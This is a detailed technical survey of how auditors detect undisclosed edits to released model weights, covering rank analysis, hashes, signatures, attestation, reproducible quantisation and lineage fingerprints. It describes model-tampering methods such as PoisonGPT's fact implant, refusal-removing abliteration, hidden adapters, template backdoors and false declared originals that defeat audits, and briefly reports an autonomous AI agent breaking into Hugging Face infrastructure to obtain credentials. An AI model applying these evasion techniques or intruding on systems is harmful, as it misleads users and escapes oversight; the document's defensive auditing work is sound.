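# Detecting undisclosed closed-form edits to released model weights

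## What closed-form edits are and what an auditor can examine

An open-weight language model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it computes with, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe how the company Mithril Security tested in July 2023 how far an altered copy could get. They changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. Then they uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, under the account name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real one.

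On ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language, the copy's accuracy differed from that of the real GPT-J by 0.1%. This is weak evidence that the edit is hard to detect, because ToxiGen doesn't test facts about the moon. But a hub that screened uploads with general benchmarks would have the same problem, since it would have to guess which fact had been changed. The model's page warned visitors that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the upload was for research, but it didn't mention the altered fact, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). The model had more than 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled it, which it did because the makers had announced what the model was. Huynh told Vice that the people who downloaded it probably knew too. The demonstration also served as advertising for Mithril Security, which was promoting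 a product that certifies where models come from.

Huynh and Hardouin made the edit without training. They used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a published method that calculates a change to the model from the old weights and the new fact. A closed-form edit is a change computed directly by a formula, with no training loop. Other formulas can remove a model's tendency to refuse requests, or blend two models into one. The edited file can have the same name, size and format as the original.

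### Weights, rank and test scores

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. A checkpoint is the set of files in which they are distributed. Most of the weights are grouped into matrices, several hundred in a typical model. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each piece of text into a long vector and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and an MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time. Each part adds its output to the vector, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

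Each layer adds to the residual stream through two writer matrices, the attention output matrix and the MLP's down-projection. Because everything a layer contributes has to pass through one of them, they are the natural place to make an edit and to look for one.

An auditor who has both the checkpoint under examination (the candidate) and the publisher's unmodified checkpoint (the original) can subtract each matrix of the original from its counterpart in the candidate to get the weight difference, ΔW. If every entry of ΔW is zero, the matrix is unchanged. Otherwise, the structure of ΔW, most usefully its rank, can help the auditor infer how the matrix was changed.

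A weight difference with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) has rank one because it is the product of a single column, (2, 1), and a single row, (1, 2). A weight difference with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) has rank two because producing it takes a sum of two such products. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into rank-one parts in order of size, and the sizes are the singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Their squares add up to the sum of the squared entries, which is 25 in both examples. The first matrix has one nonzero singular value, 5, and the second has two, 4 and 3.

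The rank-one energy is the share of the total in the largest part, σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …). It is 25/25 = 1 for the first matrix and 16/25 = 0.64 for the second. Real writer matrices have thousands of rows and columns, and a change spread evenly over 4,096 rank-one parts would have a rank-one energy of about 0.0002. A value near 1 means that nearly all of the change runs along a single direction.

Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, averaged this number over the writer matrices of the middle layers and tried the average as a test on 57 checkpoints without working refusals and 37 with benign changes. Two measures are needed to judge such a test. The false positive rate is the share of unedited or harmlessly changed checkpoints that the test flags, and it depends on where the auditor sets the threshold. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that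 the test scores a random edited checkpoint above a random unedited one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Rank-one energy alone reached an AUROC of 0.90. With the threshold set on model families other than the one under test, it detected 72% of the edited checkpoints. Its false positive rate was 11% (4 of 37 benign checkpoints), with a 95% interval of 3% to 22%.

### Where the line to training runs

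Fine-tuning runs a model on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats, often thousands of times. A closed-form edit computes the new matrix from the old one in a single calculation. The new matrix must therefore have the properties the formula imposes, while fine-tuning doesn't guarantee any particular value. For example, if an edit removes a direction from everything a matrix can output, that direction is missing from the new matrix up to rounding error, and an auditor can check for its absence.

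In practice, closed-form edits can be hard to distinguish from fine-tuning. The hardest case for an auditor is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular form of fine-tuning that leaves the large weight matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has about 16.8 million entries, a LoRA of rank 16 trains only about 131,000. The user can then merge the product into the large matrix and distribute an ordinary-looking checkpoint. The change comes from training, but its ΔW has rank 16 at most, so an auditor who finds a low-rank difference cannot conclude that a formula produced it. Hurtado found that rank-one energy over-flags benign low-rank edits for this sort of reason.

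An edit still counts as closed-form when an automated search chooses its settings. Heretic, a tool that appeared in late 2025, removes refusals from a model with a single command. It tries many settings of a directional edit and keeps those that score best. The search optimises only the settings, and a formula still computes the weights, so an auditor can expect the traces of a closed-form edit. ROME is similar on a small scale. It runs a short optimisation to choose the vector it will store, then writes that vector into the matrix in one step.

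*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), a study of how to detect changed facts, includes two methods, MEND and MALMEN, that are harder to classify because a second network, trained beforehand, calculates the change to the weights. The study leaves out methods that store new facts in add-on modules, since anyone can undo those edits by removing the module. Excluding these methods makes sense here too, because an extra module is visible in the list of files or tensors.

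### The families of edit

The best-known family of closed-form edits is directional projection, which removes or shrinks one direction in a matrix's output. When that direction controls refusal, users call the edit abliteration. Abliteration is based on a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a chat model's residual stream largely determines whether the model refuses. The edit usually changes many writer matrices at once, and the simplest version removes the same direction from each.

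ROME makes a narrower edit by adding a rank-one matrix to one MLP matrix, which changes one stored association, such as a fact about the moon landing. Its successor, MEMIT, edits many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers.

Merging combines whole models, most simply by averaging the corresponding weights of two fine-tuned versions of the same original. Task arithmetic subtracts the original's weights from those of a fine-tuned version, scales the difference, and adds it to or subtracts it from another model's weights. The formula is simple, but the weights it combines came from training, so ΔW depends on that training and need not be low-rank. An auditor who recognises a merge will usually do so by finding the other model used in it.

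Pruning and quantisation also change weights by formula. Pruning sets weights that seem to contribute little to zero, and quantisation rounds every weight to a coarser scale so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Both are usually used for compression and can usually be identified from the file's format or name. For an auditor, they mostly make other edits harder to detect. Rounding changes almost every weight, so ΔW is nonzero almost everywhere, and a rank-one edit made before the rounding is mixed with small, spread-out errors.

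Uploaders' labels are a poor guide to which family they used. *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics*, a hobbyist comparison of 23 altered versions of one Google model, sorted them by the kinds of matrices that had changed. Ten had changes to both the MLP down-projection and the attention output, three had changes to the attention output alone, and four turned out to be full fine-tunes. A companion piece, *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, lists twelve abliteration variants of a larger model, two of which are LoRA adapters.

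### Was it changed, how, and to what effect

"Has someone tampered with this model?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

An auditor can check whether the file differs from the original by comparing the two. One differing weight is enough to show that it does, so the auditor needs no theory of what edits look like. But a difference alone proves little, since converting a checkpoint to another number format changes the file even when no one meant to change the model.

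An auditor can also ask what kind of edit produced the difference. The evidence is the pattern in ΔW: which matrices changed, at what rank, and whether the same direction recurs from layer to layer. The answer is a weaker inference than the first, because several processes can leave similar patterns, as LoRA shows. The pattern also doesn't reveal the edit's purpose. Hurtado points out that rank-one energy cannot distinguish an edit that removes refusals from one that strengthens them, and the 37 benign checkpoints in that study included none of the second kind, so the real false positive rate could be higher.

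A third question is how the edit changes behaviour, which an auditor can answer only by running the model. The amount of change in the weights is a bad predictor. In *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics*, one version with 21 altered tensors (arrays of weights) complied with 93.8% of harmful test requests, although its KL divergence from the original, which measures the difference in output probabilities, was only 0.002. Another version, with 381 altered tensors and a KL divergence of 1.10, complied with only 72.0%, and its score on a school mathematics benchmark fell by 20.9 points. These are one hobbyist's measurements on a single model, but the gap is wide enough to show up even in imprecise measurements.

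The same kind of edit can affect different models differently. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) removed refusal directions from four reasoning models while the models were running. They found that this worked less reliably than in models that answer immediately, and that it typically lowered scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5–30%.

An auditor also cannot infer the method from the model's behaviour. If a model never refuses, someone may have projected a direction out of its weights or fine-tuned it on compliant answers, or its developer may never have trained it to refuse.

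### Four levels of access

How many of these questions an auditor can answer depends on what there is to examine. PoisonGPT makes a convenient yardstick.

1. The auditor has the files of both the candidate and the original. This is the strongest position, since ΔW is available for every matrix. With PoisonGPT, nearly all of ΔW should be zero and the remainder should have rank one, which would be hard to explain innocently. Everything depends on the original being authentic. Hurtado requires an attested one, meaning one with verifiable evidence of who published it.

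2. The auditor has the candidate's files only. This happens when the lineage is missing or the publisher has withdrawn the original. The weights are all readable but there is nothing to subtract, so the auditor has to look for irregularities inside the matrices themselves, such as a direction that is suspiciously absent. A lone rank-one addition like PoisonGPT's, buried in a matrix of full rank, gives much less to go on.

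3. The auditor can run the model and look inside it. Besides the answers there are now the activations, the vectors that pass through the residual stream while the model works. *Has this Fact been Edited?* found that facts edited with ROME come out with unusually high probability and leave a recognisable mark in these vectors. The auditor still has to put the right question to the model: a prompt about French cooking would not bring up the moon landing.

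4. The auditor can only send queries through an API, the usual arrangement with a hosted service. Some services return output probabilities along with the text. Where they do not, one can in theory estimate them by asking the same thing many times, as *Has this Fact been Edited?* notes. It is the weakest position for learning how a model came to behave as it does, and Hurtado, citing a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, calls black-box access alone insufficient for a rigorous audit.

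Someone who has the files and a large enough computer also has the later levels, but the computer is a real constraint. Hurtado assembled a registry of 273 checkpoints but could fully process only 71 on a single workstation with 64 GB of memory, because each required downloading the full weights and then running the model. A hub that receives thousands of uploads a day would have to choose which ones to process fully.

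### How many edited checkpoints there are

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026 in *Learning From the Best*. By September the figure had passed 3 million, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Most repositories attract little attention. Among the 967,002 that were at least six months old and at least 300 MiB, Wu and colleagues found only 66,909 with two or more likes.

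No comparable census of closed-form edits exists. The available counts cover only the removal of safety training, and they combine closed-form edits with fine-tuning. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) gives the most detailed count, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. It lists 3,471 repositories in which someone had removed the safeguards first-hand, 8,164 compressed copies of such models, 547 merges and 178 datasets. Excluding the datasets, these make up slightly under 0.5% of the repositories on the site.

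The growth is recent, and much of it is due to automation. Before Heretic, uploaders produced about 89 first-hand models a month. In the four and a half months after its release, the rate rose to about 338 a month. In early 2026, Heretic accounted for 54% of new first-hand models.

Other counts differ because they measure different things. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) put the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 in July with tags such as "abliterated" or "heretic". *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models among roughly 700,000 language models, about 1.7%, using data that ends in March 2025. That is nearly as many as 10a Labs found, from data a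 year older. The study traced relations between models, whereas 10a Labs relied mainly on keywords, so keyword searches may miss many uncensored models. But a classifier based on relations may also include models that nobody altered, and neither count is reliable enough to decide between the two explanations.

A keyword search finds only models whose makers say what they did, so it misses undisclosed edits. Even among the first-hand models that 10a Labs found, 21% gave no indication of technique. Hugging Face enforces no standard model card (the page that describes a model), so the field for the base model or the tuning method can be empty, as *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) notes. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found a card for only 67% of 1.86 million models, and found that a derived model's card is on average about half as long as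 its parent's. A maker's disclosure of an edit could therefore be lost two copies later without anyone intending it.

Research on detection has the same bias. Hurtado's edited checkpoints are public abliterations, and most of their makers advertise them as such. *Has this Fact been Edited?* uses edits that its researchers made themselves, 1,000 facts for each combination of model, method and dataset. Good results on these edits show that a test can recognise known methods, but not how well it would detect undisclosed edits or how many of those exist.

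That second gap limits what an auditor can conclude from a positive result. Hurtado's best detector, which combines weights and activations, caught 90% of edited checkpoints from unfamiliar model families at a false positive rate of 11%. Suppose a hub ran it on 1,000 unlabelled uploads, ten of them edited. It would flag nine of those ten and about 109 of the other 990, so roughly one flag in thirteen would be correct. If 100 of the 1,000 had been edited, about half the flags would be correct.

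## Securing an authentic original: hashes, signatures and attestation

An auditor can check whether a file has changed at all by comparing hashes, which requires no statistical detector and gives practically no false alarms. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string. Identical files always give the same string, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. This relies only on the assumption that nobody can construct two different files with the same hash.

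If the uploader presents the candidate as a copy of a known release, matching hashes end the audit, because the candidate is the original. If the uploader presents it as a fine-tune, the hashes will differ whether or not it contains an undisclosed edit. Hashes are still useful in that case, because the auditor must be sure that the checkpoint they subtract from the candidate is the one the publisher released.

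### Hashing every file

The auditor first notes which revision of the original to use, since a publisher can replace files under the same name, and then hashes every file in both checkpoints. Hashing is quick even for large models. A machine that hashes one gigabyte a second would take a little over two minutes on the 131 GB copy of Llama 3.1 shown in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* (2025).

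The auditor then compares the results with the publisher's values, which have to come from somewhere other than the uploader. A hash posted on the fake EleutherAI page would have matched the PoisonGPT file. The publisher's website is a better source, and so is a hash that someone else recorded when the model was released. A second copy of the model from a different site helps only if the two sites didn't get it from the same altered source.

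The hub can also be compromised. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure and obtained credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models and said the company had verified its container images and published packages, but it didn't say whether anyone had re-hashed the hosted weights. An auditor who has a model's hashes from before July could check that model independently.

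Hashes need to cover more than the weights, because a checkpoint usually comes with a configuration file, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the pieces the model reads) and a chat template. The template puts the user's messages in the format the model expects and can add text of its own, so altering it can change the model's behaviour without changing the weights. As *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes, GGUF files, the format used by llama.cpp, contain both the weights and the template, which loads automatically. A hash of the whole GGUF file therefore covers the template, but a comparison of the weight matrices would miss a change to it.

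Adapters are a bigger worry for closed-form edits. A LoRA adapter can stay in a separate file, which the software adds to the main weights when it loads the model. Removing one direction from a matrix, or changing one fact in it, is a rank-one change, and a rank-one adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs only 8,192 numbers. All the main weight files would still match the publisher's hashes. The auditor therefore has to compare the list of files as well as their contents, and treat an extra file as a finding. IBM likewise tells users verifying its Granite models to make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified any file.

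### What a signature adds

A publisher who posts a list of hashes still has to get that list to the auditor unaltered, and digital signatures help with this. The publisher signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that list.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign models, developed under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The signing tool hashes every file in the release, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The manifest can cover the weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets. The signature goes in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model.

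hsiangjenli's *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* lists the steps of verification. The software reads the signature file and checks that the signature is valid. Then it hashes the local files again, in the way the manifest prescribes, and compares the results with the manifest's list. Finally it checks one overall hash for the whole set. A changed weight makes this fail, and so does a changed template, provided that the publisher included the template in the manifest.

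According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers commonly sign only some of the files in a release, such as the weights, while other people go on modifying or adding templates and metadata. Signing the entire release and verifying it whenever the model runs would have prevented the attack in that study, but open hubs rarely work this way because they treat templates as code that users are free to change.

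The auditor also has to know whose key signed the model. OMS accepts company certificates, self-signed certificates and bare keys, and a bare key needs a trustworthy source for the same reason a bare hash does. NVIDIA has users download its certificate from the company's server. It also advises them to check the hash of the verification tool, since someone could publish a malicious package under a similar name.

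Sigstore, a widely used signing framework, ties signatures to accounts, so the signer doesn't have to guard a key for years. The signer logs in with an identity provider, receives a short-lived certificate for that account and signs with it. *Sentry* (2025), a study of how to authenticate machine-learning files, explains that Sigstore also logs the identity and the signature, and that the verifier consults that log. Whoever verifies the model must specify which identity to expect, because checking only that the signature is valid would mean accepting one from anybody with an account. For Granite, IBM gives a particular company e-mail address as the expected identity.

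Anyone can check a signature against Rekor, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. Rekor is a transparency log, which means that anyone can read it and nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. If an intruder took over a publisher's account and signed an altered model, the publisher could find the entry in the log. But the log can't prevent the signing, and it only helps if somebody monitors it.

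A valid signature proves that a particular party signed these files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't prove that the signer made the model or left it unedited. The makers of PoisonGPT could have signed their altered GPT-J under their own name, and the signature would have passed verification.

The same limit applies to honest publishers. Meta developed Llama 3.1, but NVIDIA put the "Signed" badge on the copy in its own catalogue, and users verify that copy with NVIDIA's certificate. The signature shows what NVIDIA published, so an auditor who wants to know whether Meta released the same weights still has to compare them with Meta's.

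### Who signs and who verifies

A few companies already routinely sign their models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025, and says it is the first major hub to do so. IBM provides signatures for Granite models, partly to get feedback from users. OpenSSF has worked with Kaggle, Google's data science site, on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. Automatic signing would remove most of the effort for authors, but someone who uploaded an edited model would presumably get a signature just as easily.

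Verification mostly falls to the person who downloads the model. NVIDIA and IBM both publish commands for verifying a local copy. It is unclear whether Hugging Face checks signatures on the models it hosts, so an auditor who downloads a checkpoint from there should plan to verify any signature locally.

### Why harmless conversions change the hash

A hash depends on the exact bytes of a file, so several routine operations change it. The simplest is re-sharding, where someone who uploads a copy of a large checkpoint splits it into files differently from the publisher. Every file then has a new hash, even though the weights are the same. The auditor can avoid this problem by hashing the contents of each tensor separately, since they don't depend on which file the tensor is in.

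Comparing hashes takes more care when the number format has changed. Two common formats, float16 and bfloat16, use 16 bits for each weight but space the possible values differently. Just above 1, neighbouring values are about 0.001 apart in float16 and about 0.008 apart in bfloat16, so a float16 weight of 1.001 becomes exactly 1 in bfloat16. The auditor can't recover the old value from the candidate, but can usually apply the same rounding to the original and compare hashes. Converting either format to 32-bit floating point doesn't change any values.

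Quantisation is much harder to deal with, and it affects many of the copies people run. In the 10a Labs count of models without safeguards, compressed copies outnumbered first-hand models by more than two to one. The usual 4-bit formats in llama.cpp divide the weights into small blocks. Each weight becomes a 4-bit code, and a scale for the block sets the distance between neighbouring codes. The program searches for the scale that reproduces the block with the least error. It can also use a calibration file that records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text.

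The search computes a × b + c many times. Some builds of the program round only after the addition, while others also round after the multiplication. This tiny difference can lead the search to a different scale and so change the stored codes.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured the effect by quantising the same 1.5-billion-weight model on an Apple computer and a Linux one. Each machine produced the same file every time in ten runs, but the two machines' files differed in three of the four formats tested. A compiler setting that turns off the combined rounding made the files match in all four formats. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with the setting and 10.744 without, a difference within the noise. As of September 2026, llama.cpp didn't use the setting by default.

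### Rebuilding the conversion

If a conversion is reproducible, the auditor can repeat it on the authentic original and check that the hashes match. The Debian project, which maintains a version of Linux, uses this approach to check its software, and more than 96% of the packages in one release come out identical when its test system rebuilds them. The method requires little trust because the auditor does the work personally. However, it takes computing time and, above all, the auditor must know every setting used in the conversion.

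Uploaders of quantised models rarely record those settings. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, and none recorded everything needed to repeat the quantisation. The GGUF format has no field for the compiler or processor, and only 19 of the model cards gave the version of llama.cpp. Rebuilding some of the files may still be possible, because the source weights and any calibration file were available for up to 148 of the repositories.

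They then tried to rebuild files from four repositories whose uploader discloses more than most. They couldn't reproduce any of the four 4-bit files from the model cards alone. After they supplied the uploader's compiler setting and the format of each tensor, seven of the eight files they tried (a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each model) matched exactly on a standard PC processor, and five matched on an Arm processor, the kind Apple uses. The file that failed on both came from an older version of llama.cpp, whose output depends on further details of the processor, and none of the six configurations they tried reproduced it.

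The calibration file has to be the uploader's own. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, none of its 186 entries exactly matched the uploader's. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but that was enough to change 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

Liu and Tsai started their rebuilds from the uploader's own 16-bit file, and they state that rebuilding can't detect a problem in the source weights. If the uploader had abliterated the model before making that file, the rebuild would still have matched perfectly. An auditor looking for closed-form edits therefore has to start one step earlier, from the developer's checkpoint. Liu and Tsai tested that step on one model, and the 16-bit file matched byte for byte.

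When an exact rebuild fails, a near match can't rule out a small deliberate change. To avoid false alarms across the machines and settings they tested, Liu and Tsai had to tolerate small changes to almost 0.2% of the weights, or about two million weights in their 1.5-billion-weight model. Abliteration alters whole matrices and would probably exceed that allowance, but they also made a targeted edit that changed the model's next word and passed all three of their statistical tests.

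Checking only a random sample of blocks can still take a lot of work. If m of N blocks have changed, an auditor who rebuilds k of them at random finds at least one changed block with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−km/N). Liu and Tsai use blocks of 256 weights, so a model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If 100 of them have changed, the auditor would need to rebuild about 810,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

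Typical closed-form edits are easier to catch by sampling blocks because they are less sparse. A fact edit like PoisonGPT's rewrites one MLP matrix, which holds about 1% of GPT-J's weights. If the edit changed at least one weight in every block of that matrix, sampling about 300 blocks would be enough to catch it. The auditor still has to download the whole original to check its hash.

### Derivation records and bills of materials

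Most people who download a model won't rebuild anything. Liu and Tsai therefore propose that whoever converts a model should sign a record of the source weights' hash, the conversion recipe, the calibration file, the build environment, and other components such as the tokenizer and template. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and post signed results to a public transparency log.

This puts very little burden on downloaders, but uploaders have to publish large source files and somebody has to pay for the rebuilding. At least one rebuilder also has to do the job honestly. Without any rebuilders, the record is only the converter's claim, although the signature makes that claim harder to deny later.

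Most of the technical pieces exist. SLSA, a set of industry guidelines for securing how software is built and distributed, has a build-record format whose general-purpose fields could hold the calibration file and the build settings. Liu and Tsai point out that somebody still has to make those entries mandatory for models.

A bill of materials is easier to produce and proves less. It lists a model's components, such as the base model and the datasets, in a standard format like CycloneDX or SPDX. Sharif notes in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, a 2026 proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, that both formats record a model's lineage without any cryptographic verification. An uploader can hide an edit by leaving it off the list. The list is still useful because it commits the uploader to a claim about the parent model, which the auditor can test.

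Sharif's proposal would replace such lists with a chain of signed records running from the training data to the model's output. It is an individual submission that the task force hasn't adopted. According to Liu and Tsai, the proposal includes a hash of the quantisation program but not the information needed to build an equivalent program on another machine.

### Attesting the running model

An auditor who can only query a hosted model has no file to hash, but the provider could use hardware attestation to show the hash of the weights its server loaded. The auditor could then compare that hash with the publisher's. Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can sign a statement about which program it ran and on which inputs. The same hardware could certify that an approved program had quantised a particular checkpoint, which would help when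 nobody can repeat the conversion exactly.

Attestation requires more trust from the auditor than a rebuild does. Liu and Tsai assume that the hardware isolates the program, that nobody can forge the hardware's statements, and that its measurements match what ran. Somebody must also have reviewed the approved program, because the hardware can confirm that the program ran but not that it was written correctly. Liu and Tsai therefore treat attestation as a fallback, and they leave its security for future work.

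The provider also has to own suitable hardware and agree to use it, and an outside auditor can't force the provider to do either. Sharif found no production system that signs each output to tie it to a specific model version and its training data. Even a working system would only identify the file. If the provider had loaded an abliterated checkpoint, the statement would be genuine and contain that checkpoint's hash, so the auditor would notice only by knowing which hash to expect.

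### Mistaken and false originals

Authentic files don't help if they belong to the wrong model. Developers often release a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version under almost the same name, so an auditor can easily mix them up. Hurtado tested the effect of this mistake by comparing an abliterated version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with the pretrained model instead of the instruction-tuned one it came from. The rank-one energy fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough for the audit to catch the edit.

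The weight difference in that test contained both the abliteration and the changes from instruction tuning. Abliteration still stood out because it was the dominant low-rank change. This is reassuring about honest mistakes, but it is one example with a strong edit. A single altered fact might be much harder to see among those changes, and Hurtado didn't test one.

A falsely declared original is far more damaging. Hurtado also ran the audit with an already abliterated sibling declared as the original, and the edited checkpoint passed in both cases tried. When both checkpoints contain the same kind of edit, subtracting their weights cancels much of it. The half of Hurtado's detector that compares activations also failed, because it too measures the candidate against the declared original. In the extreme case, the uploader names the candidate as its own original, so the weight difference ΔW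 is exactly zero and the audit cannot find anything.

Two cases are enough to show the failure, since it follows from the arithmetic. Hurtado concludes that an auditor should refuse any original the uploader supplies and accept only one with a hash signed by the publisher or a lineage attested by hardware. An attempt to deceive would then show up as a failed attestation. Hurtado also suggests, but hasn't tested, running the refusal audit on the declared parent, which might expose an earlier edit. That second audit would need its own authentic original.

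## Finding the parent of a checkpoint with missing or doubtful lineage

An auditor who doesn't accept the uploader's choice of original must find the candidate's actual parent, because ΔW measures how the candidate was changed only if the subtracted weights are the parent's. A signed lineage record would identify the parent, but few uploads have one. The candidate's configuration file narrows the search, since the auditor can subtract only matrices of the same shape. However, developers often choose the same dimensions, so several unrelated models may fit.

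To choose among candidate parents, the auditor can use a lineage fingerprint, a measurement that stays nearly the same when someone fine-tunes, compresses or edits a model but differs between models trained separately. A model hub could fingerprint every major release once, store the results and compare each upload with them all. The best match is only a hypothesis, so the auditor then has to download that release, verify its files and subtract its weights from the checkpoint's.

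### Fingerprints from the weights

HuRef, which Boyi Zeng and colleagues presented in 2024, builds on the observation that further training barely changes the direction of a pretrained model's weights. Its simpler score is the cosine of the angle between two models' weights, each listed in the same order as one long vector. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tang, Wu and colleagues retested this score on seven model families in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) and got an average of 0.91 for related pairs and 0.03 for unrelated ones.

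A typical closed-form edit would hardly change this score. If someone removes one direction from the output of a matrix with 4,096 output dimensions, and that direction holds an average share (1/4,096) of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm, the cosine between the old and new matrices is √(1 − 1/4,096), or about 0.9999.

The plain cosine has a different weakness. It compares weights position by position, but the same model can be written down in many ways. Attention uses its query and key matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. If P reorders the columns of both matrices in the same way, the product becomes W_Q P Pᵀ W_Kᵀ, which equals the old product because P Pᵀ is the identity matrix. The model still computes the same thing, but the position-by-position comparison fails. HuRef's second score therefore compares quantities that reordering leaves unchanged. In the reordering tests by Tang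 and colleagues, this score stayed at 1.00 while the plain cosine fell as low as 0.04. An auditor who sees that pattern has to undo the reordering before subtracting anything.

Long further training lowers both scores more. Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens (pieces of text), had a plain cosine of 0.53 with its parent and an invariant score of only 0.02. In *ATTNDIFF*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) computed what should be the same invariant score for the same two models and got 0.51. The score evidently depends on implementation details, so an auditor can't reuse a threshold from another paper.

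A newer method needs much less data per model. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the gate matrices, which in many current models control how strongly each intermediate value in the MLP counts. The method divides the 128 largest singular values of each gate matrix by their sum to get shares pᵢ, then computes the effective number of directions, exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). Four equal singular values give 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6 because one direction dominates.

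The method then averages these numbers over eight groups of neighbouring layers, giving a fingerprint of eight numbers. The similarity score is the squared correlation between two fingerprints. Among 29 pairs of models, fine-tuned and specialised versions scored at least 0.97 against their relatives, and pruned, quantised or distilled versions (distilled models are trained on another model's output) scored at least 0.91. No unrelated pair scored above 0.23.

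The separation was less clean on a larger set of 120 pairs. With 64 singular values and a threshold of 0.9, the score correctly matched 27 of 30 related pairs and wrongly matched 4 of 90 unrelated ones. At that false positive rate of 4.4%, a hub that compared one upload with 1,000 unrelated releases would expect about 44 false matches. He et al. say that such collisions in large registries need further study.

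The method also can't separate close siblings. Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version score 1.0000 against each other, so a candidate derived from either would match both. The auditor can choose between them by subtracting each one's weights from the candidate's and keeping the one that leaves the smaller difference. Subtracting the wrong sibling can obscure traces of an edit, as it did in Hurtado's test.

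The gate fingerprint stays exactly the same if someone abliterates a model by editing only its writer matrices, which don't include the gate matrices, or changes one fact in a down-projection. It therefore works well for finding the parent of a model edited this way, but it can't detect the edit. It wouldn't help with PoisonGPT, because GPT-J, the model PoisonGPT was made from, has no gate matrices.

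### Fingerprints from activations

REEF, a method published in 2025, runs both models on the same 200 questions and records one activation vector per question. The two models' vectors may have different lengths, so REEF compares them using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, CKA builds a 200 by 200 table of dot products that shows which questions produce similar vectors. It centres both tables and takes the cosine between them.

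With so few questions, this calculation is biased upward. Tang and colleagues applied it to two unrelated sets of random vectors, using 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions, and got a similarity of 0.976. Random vectors in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the only large entries in each table are on the diagonal, where each vector is compared with itself. This makes the two tables look alike whatever the vectors contain. For n random samples in d dimensions, the score is roughly d/(d + n), which here is 8,192/8,392, or 0.976. A corrected estimator, which ignores the diagonal, gave 0.001.

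Correcting the bias doesn't make REEF reliable, though. Seven separately trained models still had corrected similarities of 0.61 to 0.80. When Tang and colleagues replaced all the weights with random ones, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so most of the excess seems to come from training. Models that learn from similar text apparently develop similar representations. A small Qwen3 model was closer to a Qwen2.5 model (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

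In the main comparison, REEF wrongly matched all 672 unrelated pairs at its usual threshold of 0.5. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues report no false matches among 33 unrelated models using the same method and threshold.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, AttnDiff, measures how attention shifts when a one-word edit changes a sentence's meaning. One of their examples replaces "never" with "always" in a statement that parallel lines never intersect. In every attention head (one of the parallel units that determine which earlier words the model draws on), they subtract one sentence's attention pattern from the other's and keep the three largest singular values of the difference. They do this for 60 sentence pairs, then use CKA to compare the results across models. Processing a model with seven billion weights takes about five minutes on one graphics card.

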